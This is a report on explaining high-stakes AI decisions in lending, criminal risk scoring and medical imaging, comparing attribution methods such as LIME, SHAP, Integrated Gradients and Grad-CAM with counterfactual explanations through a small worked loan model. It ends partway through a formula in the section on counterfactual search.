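# Explaining high-stakes AI decisions: what mattered, what would change the outcome, and whether the explanation is faithful

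## Three questions about one decision

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a system produced a given output. In the early 1970s, MYCIN, a research program that diagnosed bloodstream infections, could already list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. A model that learns from data has no such rules to list. Its developers supply examples, a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and in most cases nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular person got a particular result.

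This is a nuisance when the output is a film recommendation, but a more serious problem when it helps decide whether someone gets a loan, goes home before trial or has a biopsy.

### Loans, risk scores and scans

A lender's model uses facts about an applicant, mostly from the credit record, to estimate how likely the applicant is to default. If the estimate is too high, the lender refuses credit. The New York Fed's *SCE Credit Access Survey* (2026) put the rejection rate for credit of any kind over the previous twelve months at 16.1 percent in June, down from 23.1 percent a year earlier. Lenders have used simple scorecards for decades and are now adopting machine learning, which can detect relationships that hold only for some borrowers or only for some combinations of facts. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) cites simulations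 in which such models raised approval rates by as much as 4 percent, or roughly two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages at 2023 volumes. Applicants can therefore benefit from these more complex models, but the models are harder to explain, and US law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons.

Criminal courts and prisons use models to score the risk that a person will offend again. Almost every US state uses such tools, whether before trial, at sentencing, in prison management or for parole, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page by the US privacy advocacy group EPIC. COMPAS, one of the best known, uses 15 factors, according to *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010). About a third of the information comes from official records, a third from the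 defendant's answers to a questionnaire and a third from a scripted interview. COMPAS produces separate estimates for several outcomes, including new offences, violence and failure to appear in court. A simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age, past misconduct and a few other factors to produce three risk scores. A separate framework then translates the scores into recommended release conditions, which the judge can disregard, according to Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*. The federal prison system uses PATTERN, which consultants for the National Institute of Justice built to score the risk of crime after release. The defendant or prisoner is the person most directly affected by these scores. Blomberg and colleagues cite research showing that people held before trial are more likely to lose touch with family, doctors and work. If a score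 is too low and the person commits a crime after release, the victims of that crime are affected too.

In medical imaging, the model receives a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, as a grid of pixels. It typically outputs a score for the presence of a disease. A doctor usually reviews that score and has to decide what to do when it conflicts with their own reading. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) cites a field study of a radiology department where AI slowed the radiologists down because its recommendations often conflicted with their judgment. The radiologists couldn't see the reasons for the recommendations, so they often kept to their own diagnoses. That may have been right in some cases and wrong in others, and a mistake could mean a missed disease or treatment for a disease the patient didn't have.

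### From a score to an explanation

The three settings share a structure, so the same terms apply to all of them. A *feature* is one input to the model, such as an applicant's income, the number of prior arrests, or a single pixel. The model uses the features to compute a *score*, which is a number for each case. The *threshold* is the cut-off that turns the score into a decision.

Much of the confusion about explanations comes from treating a model's score as the decision itself. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that refusing someone credit is different from predicting that they will default. A lender may accept an applicant with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough to cover the risk. People choose the threshold, and they can move it without changing the model. Explaining why a score is high is therefore not enough to explain why the lender refused.

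A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model is built. Two forms are most common in practice. An *attribution* assigns each feature a number for its share in one output; for an image, software usually displays these numbers as a heat map over the picture. A *counterfactual explanation* is a slightly changed version of the case for which the model decides differently. An everyday example is "With a higher income, this applicant would have got the loan."

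Because the explanation comes from a separate procedure, it can be wrong about the model. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model behaves or computes. It is *plausible* if it seems reasonable to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers had often confused the two.

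### Who needs which answer

People who ask for an explanation of a decision may want any of three things:

- What mattered? Which features pushed the score up or down, and by how much?
- What would flip the decision? Is there a small change to the case that leads to the other outcome?
- Is the explanation faithful? Does it describe this model, or only a story that fits the result?

An applicant who wants the loan cares mainly about what would change the decision. A typical question, given in *Holistic Explainable AI (H-XAI)* (Lakkaraju, Valluru and Srivastava, 2025), is whether the lender would have approved a smaller amount. An applicant who suspects a mistake in the credit file instead needs to know which entries counted against them, so they can check those first. US consumers already receive a rough answer to this second question. FICO, whose credit scores most US lenders use, supplies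 each score with a short list of the areas that affected it most, ranked by effect.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes a doctor who receives a high-risk alert about a patient and must quickly understand the prediction well enough to decide whether to intervene. The doctor needs to know what mattered to the model and whether it was medically relevant. The explanation must also be faithful, because a heat map that highlights the lung is reassuring only if the model really used the lung. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that an unfaithful explanation could lead the doctor to rely on the model for the wrong reasons.

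Medical staff and others seem to expect more explanation the more a system influences treatment. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), a study at a European university hospital, the minimum transparency that participants required before adopting a system rose steadily as its task moved from informing a patient, through informing a clinician, to triage, diagnosis and treatment. The study was small, with 29 respondents to its opening survey. Although 13 of them had never encountered the idea of AI transparency before, 25 rated it important or very important. Patients have the most at stake, but *Beyond Technocratic XAI* warns that designing explanations around the clinician risks leaving them out altogether.

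For an auditor looking for discrimination, faithfulness matters most. Shanklin and colleagues argue that if explanations did not have to be faithful, a creditor could name an innocuous factor when the actual basis for the refusal was a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The auditor also needs more than explanations of single cases, because checking whether a model systematically favours some groups requires examining many decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues use a separate set of statistical comparisons for this.

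### Why one answer does not supply the others

Suppose an attribution shows that annual income and loan amount were the two most important features in a loan refusal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues ask what the applicant can do with this information. A higher income or a smaller loan might have been enough on its own, the applicant might have needed both, or even both might have fallen short. The attribution is compatible with all of these possibilities because it divides a score among the features without showing where the approval threshold lies or how the features combine to reach it.

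Conversely, knowing that a smaller loan would have led to approval does not reveal whether the loan amount contributed more to the score than income did. Several changes may each have been enough for approval, in which case none of them is the only reason for the refusal. For one refused applicant, Fernández-Loría and colleagues list three such changes: an average loan amount, an average income, or average credit scores, with everything else left as it was.

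A true answer also doesn't have to be useful. The same paper describes a hypothetical system that warns a man he has a high risk of heart attack, and explains that it would not have warned him if he had not been male. This explanation may be entirely accurate, and an auditor might find it very interesting, but it gives the man nothing to act on.

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. The central claim of a counterfactual explanation can be checked directly by running the model on the changed case and seeing whether the decision changes. A list of each feature's share of the score has no equally simple test, because there is more than one defensible way to divide a score among features. Faithfulness is even harder to check for language models, which can write fluent explanations of their own outputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*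 (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect measures of faithfulness, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Even a faithful explanation doesn't show that the decision was right. It may accurately describe a bad model, which gives a critic accurate grounds for objecting to the decision.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

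These differences are easier to see in a model whose workings are fully known. Take a lender that looks at four features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0), and computes a score for default risk:

s = −6 + 3D + 2.5Q + 4HU

The lender refuses credit when s is above 0. Each feature corresponds to a category in FICO's published description of its scores.

| Feature | Meaning of the value 1 | Effect on s | Related FICO category and its weight |
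| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | a past delinquency (a late or missed payment) | +3 | payment history, 35% |
| Q | many credit inquiries (lenders' checks of the applicant's file) | +2.5 | new credit, 10% |
| H | a short credit history | +4, only together with U | length of credit history, 15% |
| U | high use of available credit | +4, only together with H | amounts owed, 30% |

The model has no feature for FICO's fifth category, the mix of credit types. FICO's percentages show only that the model's features are realistic. They are general weights for a different score, where, unlike in the model, higher is better for the applicant, and they have no bearing on the numbers 3, 2.5 and 4.

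Those three numbers come from a hypothetical case that Shanklin and colleagues use to discuss the reasons lenders give for refusals. In their case, delinquency and inquiries each raise the score independently, while a short history and high utilization raise it by 4 only when they occur together. This report adds the constant −6 and the threshold of 0 because the effects alone do not yield a decision.

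The score s is in *log-odds*, a common scale for models that estimate probabilities. If p is the probability of default, s is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A score of 0 means default and repayment are equally likely, and each added point multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. We use a threshold of 0 to keep the arithmetic simple, though a real lender would presumably refuse applicants at much lower odds of default.

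An applicant with none of the four features scores −6, which is a default probability of about 1 in 400. With a past delinquency and nothing else, the score is −3, or just under 5 percent. The product HU equals 1 only if H and U are both 1, so a short history alone or high utilization alone leaves the score at −6. An applicant with both, and nothing else, scores −2, or about 12 percent. A lender's data might show such a pattern because a new borrower who uses little credit may pose little risk, as may an established borrower who uses a lot. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and it is a simple example of the context-specific patterns that FinRegLab credits machine learning with capturing.

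With four yes-or-no features, there are only sixteen possible applicants, so a reader can work out the score for any of them and check any explanation of a decision against what the model does. An applicant can't do this with a real underwriting model, and even the lender may have to learn about the model by giving it altered applications and observing the output.

The applicant in the worked example has all four features: a past delinquency, many inquiries, a short history and high utilization. The score is −6 + 3 + 2.5 + 4 = 3.5, which corresponds to a default probability of about 97 percent. Because the score is above 0, the lender refuses the loan, and no loan officer reviews the case.

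## What mattered: how attribution methods divide up a score

Two of the four numbers in an attribution for the refused applicant seem easy to assign: 3 for the past delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. Short history and high utilization add the other 4 points only in combination, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide those points between them. Real models can contain many such joint effects, and attribution methods differ mainly in how they treat them.

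### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They reasoned that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME fits a simple model, called a *surrogate*, to that neighbourhood and presents the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation. It needs only the original model's outputs, so it works on any model. With yes-or-no features, the steps are:

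1. Make altered copies of the case x by switching some of its features off at random.
2. Run the original model f on each copy z and record the output f(z).
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the case: π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)²/σ²), where d is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Find the linear surrogate g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … that minimises the weighted squared error, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², usually with a cap on the number of features it may use.

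For text, switching a feature off means deleting a word. For images, it means greying out a patch of similar pixels.

Attributions can expose flaws in a model that a developer would trust based on its accuracy alone. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with either subject.

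The loan model has only sixteen possible applicants, so LIME doesn't need to sample. If all sixteen count equally, the best linear surrogate is −7 + 3D + 2.5Q + 2H + 2U, which gives our applicant 2.5 when the true score is 3.5. If LIME instead uses only the applicant and the four copies that each differ in one feature, the surrogate becomes −10 + 3D + 2.5Q + 4H + 4U, because removing either H or U from a file that has both lowers the score by the full 4 points. This surrogate reproduces those five scores exactly, but for an applicant with none of the four features it gives −10, while the model gives −6.

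Delinquency ranks first in the wide neighbourhood but behind both history and utilization in the narrow one. Between these extremes, the ranking depends on σ. With all sixteen cases included and distance measured in a straight line, H and U each have a weight of 4/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), while D and Q keep their weights of 3 and 2.5.

| Width σ | Weight of a copy with one feature changed | H and U, each | Ranking |
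| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very large | 1 | 2.00 | D, Q, then H and U |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.92 | D, then H and U, then Q |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 3.93 | H and U, then D, Q |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggested measuring the surrogate's fit and showing it to the user. That is of limited help here. The narrow surrogate fits its own five cases perfectly and the wide one doesn't, but the applicant can't tell from this which neighbourhood is relevant. In practice, random sampling also adds some noise. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to it, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations that users shouldn't overlook.

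### Shapley values and SHAP: an average over all orders

A different approach starts from a *reference*, a comparison case that the literature also calls a baseline or background. Switch the features one at a time from their reference values to the applicant's values, and note how much the score changes at each step. The change may depend on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and average. The result for each feature is its *Shapley value*, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost among the people who incurred it. As a formula, with n features:

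φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The reference is an applicant with none of the four features, whose score is −6. The features can be added in 24 orders. D adds 3 points in every order and Q adds 2.5. H adds nothing in the 12 orders where it comes before U, and 4 points in the 12 where it comes after. The Shapley values are therefore D 3, Q 2.5, H 2 and U 2. They sum to 9.5, the difference between −6 and 3.5.

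Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this idea. They proved that, given a fixed rule for representing absent features, only Shapley values satisfy all three of the following conditions. The base value and the attributions must add up to the model's output. An absent feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its attribution must not fall.

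They also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if its closeness weights are replaced with a specific set. For four features, the new weights are infinite for the applicant and the reference, 0.25 for copies with one or three features switched on, and 0.125 for copies with two. The infinite weights force the surrogate to match the model's scores for both the applicant and the reference, so its coefficients add up to the full 9.5-point difference. LIME's wide surrogate has the same coefficients but misses the applicant's score by a point.

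The time needed for exact calculation grows quickly with the number of features. A model with 30 features has over a billion feature sets, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large cases. Software therefore usually relies on sampling or on the structure of a particular type of model. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes provable bounds on the exact Shapley values of neural networks. These bounds account for calculation error, but a user still has to decide which Shapley value to calculate.

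### Integrated Gradients: adding up small changes along a path

For a neural network, it takes less computation to start with the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. If we extend the loan formula to fractional inputs, its gradient at the applicant's values is 3 for D, 2.5 for Q, and 4 each for H and U. The narrow version of LIME gives the same numbers.

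*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates a well-known weakness of gradients with a function of one input. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though it is the only reason the output is 1.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the case x and adds up the gradients on the way:

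IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions again sum to f(x) − f(x′). For images, the reference is often a black image. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, far fewer than a Shapley calculation over 10,000 pixels would take.

On the loan model with the all-zero reference, the gradient for H at a fraction α of the way along the path is 4α, which averages to 2. Integrated Gradients therefore gives D 3, Q 2.5, H 2 and U 2, the same values as the Shapley calculation. But halfway along the path all four features equal 0.5, which no applicant can have, and the model's behavior at such points affects the attributions. Suppose the joint term were 4H²U instead of 4HU. All sixteen applicants would get the same scores, since H is always 0 or 1. But Integrated Gradients would give H 2.67 and U 1.33, while the Shapley values would stay at 2 and 2.

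Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight line by arguing that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four replacement uniqueness results, each with its own set of conditions.

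### Grad-CAM: a heat map from a late layer

Many medical image models are convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector produces a coarse grid of numbers that records where in the picture its pattern occurs and how strongly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the grids from the last convolutional layer into a single heat map, or *saliency map*. Write y for the score of the class in question, such as pneumonia, and Aᵏ for the grid of detector k. The calculation has two main steps:

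1. Take the gradient of y with respect to every cell of Aᵏ and average over the Z cells of the grid. This gives one weight per detector: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
2. Add up the grids with those weights and set any negative result to zero: L = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose two detectors have weights 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell where they respond with 4 and 5, the map shows 2 − 1 = 1. Where they respond with 1 and 5, the sum is −0.5, which the map shows as 0.

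In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is 14 by 14 cells, and software enlarges it to the size of the image. Such a map can show a region but not the edge of a small lesion. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those areas probably belong to other classes, so the map a doctor sees leaves out whatever counted against the diagnosis. Unlike SHAP and Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM has no explicit reference, and its values don't add up to the score. The brightness of an area therefore has no unit and shows little more than how that area compares with the rest of the same picture.

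### The choices behind the numbers

The loan example shows how much an attribution depends on choices that usually go unreported. The table gives exact Shapley values for the same applicant and model.

| Quantity | Reference | D | Q | H | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score (log-odds) | none of the four features | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Score (log-odds) | approved applicant with U = 0 and the rest 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
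| Score (log-odds) | average over a hypothetical population | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Probability of default, in percentage points | none of the four features | 24.4 | 19.6 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Decision (1 = refusal, 0 = approval) | none of the four features | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

The second row compares the applicant with someone who scores −0.5 and gets the loan. Their files are identical except that this person's utilization is lower, so utilization receives all 4 points.

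The third row averages over references from an invented population in which 20 percent have a delinquency, 20 percent have many inquiries, 10 percent have a short history and half have high utilization, all independently. Short history now ranks first, mainly because it is rare. High utilization distinguishes this applicant less because half the population shares it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls Shapley values "a family of definitions", one for each choice of background.

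The last two rows use the same reference as the first and change only the quantity being explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that a model of this type has three outputs one might explain: the log-odds, the probability and the yes-or-no decision. Delinquency is the top reason for the log-odds but comes third for the probability. For the decision, delinquency and inquiries get only a twelfth each, because in this model the lender refuses only applicants with both a short history and high utilization. A lender who runs SHAP on the log-odds to explain a refusal is therefore answering a slightly different question.

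Attribution methods also differ in how they divide credit for joint effects. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. With a reference of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because only that input limits the output. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective", and it's hard to see what fact about the model could show which is right.

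Attribution is harder when features are correlated. The *marginal* (or interventional) version switches a feature off by replacing its value with values from other people's files and leaving everything else alone. This can create impossible people, such as someone with no credit history and a long record of late payments, for whom the model's output may be arbitrary. The *conditional* version avoids this by averaging only over people who share the applicant's known values, but it can give a share of the score to features the model ignores. Suppose the lender's file includes an under-25 indicator that the formula doesn't use, and that in the data the people under 25 are exactly those with a short history. The conditional version then gives the indicator and the short history the same share, because knowing one tells you the other.

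In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on data from diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such a result that a model uses a protected characteristic. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) confirms that only the marginal version guarantees a zero for unused features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional averages, but to make the calculation practical they offered approximations that assume independent features, so "SHAP values" can refer to either version.

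Correlation also affects which model the lender ends up with. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, retrained models on the same data with different random seeds and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets. Their example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Over 20 retrainings, income can rank first about half the time and the ratio the other half. They give a computer-checked proof that, under such correlation, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. The proof is four lines long and relies mostly on its premise that equally good models rank the features in opposite orders. Averaging over 25 or more models gives a stable ranking, but that ranking contains ties and no longer describes the one model that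 made the decision. These rankings measure a feature's importance across a whole data set, and the reasons for one person's refusal could be more or less stable.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, it is unsafe to infer from a feature's attribution how changing the feature would change the score. People often make this inference, taking a positive number to mean that raising the feature raises the score, and zero to mean that the feature makes no difference. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

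The theorem covers every method with two properties. It is *complete* if the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the reference. It is *linear* if, whenever a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets what it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. There are also two assumptions about the setting:

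- The feature can vary within some range around its present value, and the reference includes values outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this.

Under these conditions, someone who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than a random guess at whether the model's output rises or falls as the feature increases near the case. The same is true for any other two ways the model might respond to the feature there. More precisely, for any rule that turns the attribution into an answer, the worst-case rate of correct detections is no higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms.

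We can see why in a model with one feature, such as income. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output for this applicant minus its average output over the reference. Whatever the model does at incomes close to the applicant's, we can leave that behaviour unchanged and still produce any attribution by changing the outputs at distant incomes, which raises or lowers the average. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

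The theorem doesn't cover the loan model, because the model's features take only two values, but the same mistake is possible there. With the near-identical approved applicant as reference, H has an attribution of 0, yet removing the short history would lower the score by 4. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a related result, constructing models where a feature that matters for the prediction has a SHAP score of exactly zero. Earlier examples involved classifiers, and the newer ones extend to regression and to continuous models.

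A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether ordinary models behave this badly. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could reveal if the output is sensitive to a feature and which direction of change in the feature raises the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tables but were no better than guessing on images. The networks were small, and the questions were about local changes, which favours local methods. Still, the results are fairly strong evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived models.

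The theorem doesn't rule out linear models, where these methods all recover the right answer, or small enough changes, where the gradient does too. Another option is to query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms and over 90 percent of real sensitivities detected, provided the output can't change faster than the inputs. Methods that look for changes that would flip a decision start from such direct queries.

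### How often methods disagree, and what people do about it

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in US companies who use these tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the results often conflicted. Most compared the top features, their order and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Almost nobody compared the numbers themselves, since the methods use different units.

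Krishna and colleagues built six measures of agreement from these answers. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. In the loan example, the wide and narrow versions of LIME have zero agreement on this measure for k = 2, because the top two features are delinquency and inquiries in one version and history and utilization in the other.

They then compared six methods on real data. One test used a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS's high and low risk labels from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit data set with twenty features. It was severe for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP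 agreed closely about which large patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 for individual pixels.

Some of this disagreement is surely not error. In the COMPAS tests, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs consistently disagreed. We would expect this if the first pair measures how the output responds to a small change in the input and the second measures how the output came to differ from that of a reference input. For the loan applicant, 4 points for short history is correct as an answer about small changes, and 2 is one defensible answer about the difference from a clean file.

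How people resolve these conflicts is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which one they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP's in 67 percent of the cases where it was an option. They often justified their choices by citing the method's theory, its publication date or their own intuition. Choosing by intuition means choosing the most plausible explanation, which may not be the faithful one. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and about a third had no way to decide. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful, which is hard to do. The samples are small, but the answers gave no sign of a standard procedure in the field.

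*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This may make a model easier to work with, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model. The training also produces a new model, which the lender then has to explain.

### Credit for features unrelated to the outcome

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection that would remain even if all attribution methods agreed. Its example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to subtract the part of the reading that age accounts for. Age therefore improves the prediction without being informative about the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*.

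In an invented example, normal blood pressure is 80 plus the patient's age, and the model's score is the patient's reading minus normal. A 70-year-old with a reading of 150 scores 0, and so does the reference patient, a 40-year-old with a reading of 120. Shapley values give the 70-year-old's blood pressure +30 and age −30. A doctor reading this could easily think that being old protects against the disease.

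Haufe and colleagues collect proofs that Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and gradients can all give weight to suppressors, although for Shapley values this may depend on how one represents absent features. They conclude that these methods can't reliably serve several of their advertised purposes. A doctor can't dismiss a model just because it gives weight to a feature that medicine considers irrelevant, since the model may be using that feature to correct another measurement. A large weight on sex in a hiring model doesn't prove that the model favours one sex, since the model may be using sex to remove a difference between the sexes from some other feature.

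I think the attribution in the example is right about the model, but only about the model. The model does subtract age, and anyone who wants to know how it computes its score should be told so. But people usually want to learn from an attribution whether the model's reasons are good, and for that they also need to know how the features relate to one another in the data. The coefficients of a simple linear model are easy to misread in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to post-hoc explanations.

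### The defence: a precise answer to a stated comparison

Defenders of attribution can accept nearly all of these results. Sundararajan and Najmi, who documented how many different Shapley values are in use, also offer the most direct response. In the version they call Baseline Shapley, the user chooses one reference case, and a feature that is switched off takes its value from that case. The first two rows of the table of Shapley values above are examples. Once the reference is fixed, the difference between its score and the score being explained is a fact about the model, and Baseline Shapley is provably the only way of dividing that difference that meets a certain set of conditions. A feature that the model doesn't use always gets zero.

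On this view, "How important was utilization?" is incomplete, so it has several answers. Once the comparison is specified, as in "How much does utilization contribute to the difference between this applicant and one with a clean file?", the answer is 2 points. The impossibility theorems don't contradict this, because they concern using the answer to predict the effect of a change.

The defence seems right to me, but the attribution mixes two kinds of number that a reader can't tell apart. The 3 points for delinquency are the same in every order, so they describe the model directly. The 2 points each for history and utilization come from a rule for splitting a joint effect. Reporting 4 points for the combination would be more informative.

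Stating the reference also doesn't settle which reference to use. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), lenders commonly choose the reasons they send to refused applicants from the features with the top SHAP or LIME scores, even though the applicant may be unable to change those features. Shanklin and colleagues examine a US bank's proposed procedure, which ranks possible sets of reasons by their average Baseline Shapley contribution, and argue that the mathematics alone doesn't justify the choices behind it. For the applicant in the example, a lender with room for one reason would write "past delinquency" if it compared the file with a clean one, "short credit history" if it used the invented population, and "high utilization" if it used the near-identical applicant who got the loan.

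## What would flip the decision: how counterfactual methods search for a change

A notice that named the past delinquency would be accurate, but clearing it would not get this applicant the loan. The score would drop from 3.5 to 0.5, which is still above the threshold. Counterfactual methods look for changes that would be enough to flip the decision. In a model this small, a reader can try every possible change.

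| Change to the file | New score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no past delinquency (D = 0) | 0.5 | refusal |
| few inquiries (Q = 0) | 1 | refusal |
| longer credit history (H = 0) | −0.5 | approval |
| lower utilization (U = 0) | −0.5 | approval |
| no delinquency and few inquiries (D = 0, Q = 0) | −2 | approval |

With a clean file as the baseline, delinquency and inquiries have the largest Shapley values, but changing either one alone can't flip the decision. The applicant has to lose 3.5 points, and delinquency accounts for only 3 and inquiries for 2.5. Changing either history or utilization is enough, because it removes their whole 4-point joint effect.

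Fernández-Loría and colleagues described this gap in 2020. In one of their examples, a system acts when the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ is at least 1, and the case being explained has all three features. A₃ has the largest Shapley value, 10 against 6 for each of the others, but it can never affect the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is present, the score is at least 1 without A₃, and if neither is present, A₃ adds nothing.

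Calculating Shapley values for the decision instead of the score correctly gives A₃ zero, and A₁ and A₂ get ½ each. Both of those features have to change to flip the decision, but they would still get ½ each if the score were simply A₁A₂, where changing either one is enough. Moving the threshold causes a similar problem in the loan example. If the lender raised it from 0 to 0.75, clearing the delinquency would be enough for approval, but the Shapley values of the score would not change.

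Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a set of features whose change flips the decision, with no smaller part of the set being enough. The loan applicant has three such explanations: utilization, history, and the pair of delinquency and inquiries. Their search finds them as follows:

1. Change each feature on its own and record the new score.
2. Take the set of changes with the lowest score. If it flips the decision, strip out anything superfluous and record it as an explanation. If it doesn't, add each remaining feature to it in turn and record those scores.
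3. Skip any set that contains an explanation already found, and repeat until the sets or the allotted number of steps run out.

On the loan model, the search finds history and utilization first. It then tries delinquency, which leaves the score at 0.5, and adds inquiries to find the pair. On real data from the platform Lending Club, with twelve features and a simulated approval rule, the search found six explanations for one refusal and fifteen for another. SHAP ranked the same features highest for both applicants, but the applicants shared only one explanation, a smaller loan.

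The search needs a replacement value for each feature, and the choice of value affects the explanation just as the reference affects an attribution. The first Lending Club applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower, but only $123 more than a model predicted for approved applicants with similar files. A smaller loan was one of the six explanations when the search used averages, but when it used the predicted values, the only explanation left was income, which was $32,568 below the prediction.

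### Searching when features can take any value

Nobody can list every possible income or account balance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a method for such cases. They wanted an explanation that a company could give without disclosing its model and that a layperson could use. Their method looks for the changed case x′ that solves

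min over x′, max over λ:  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

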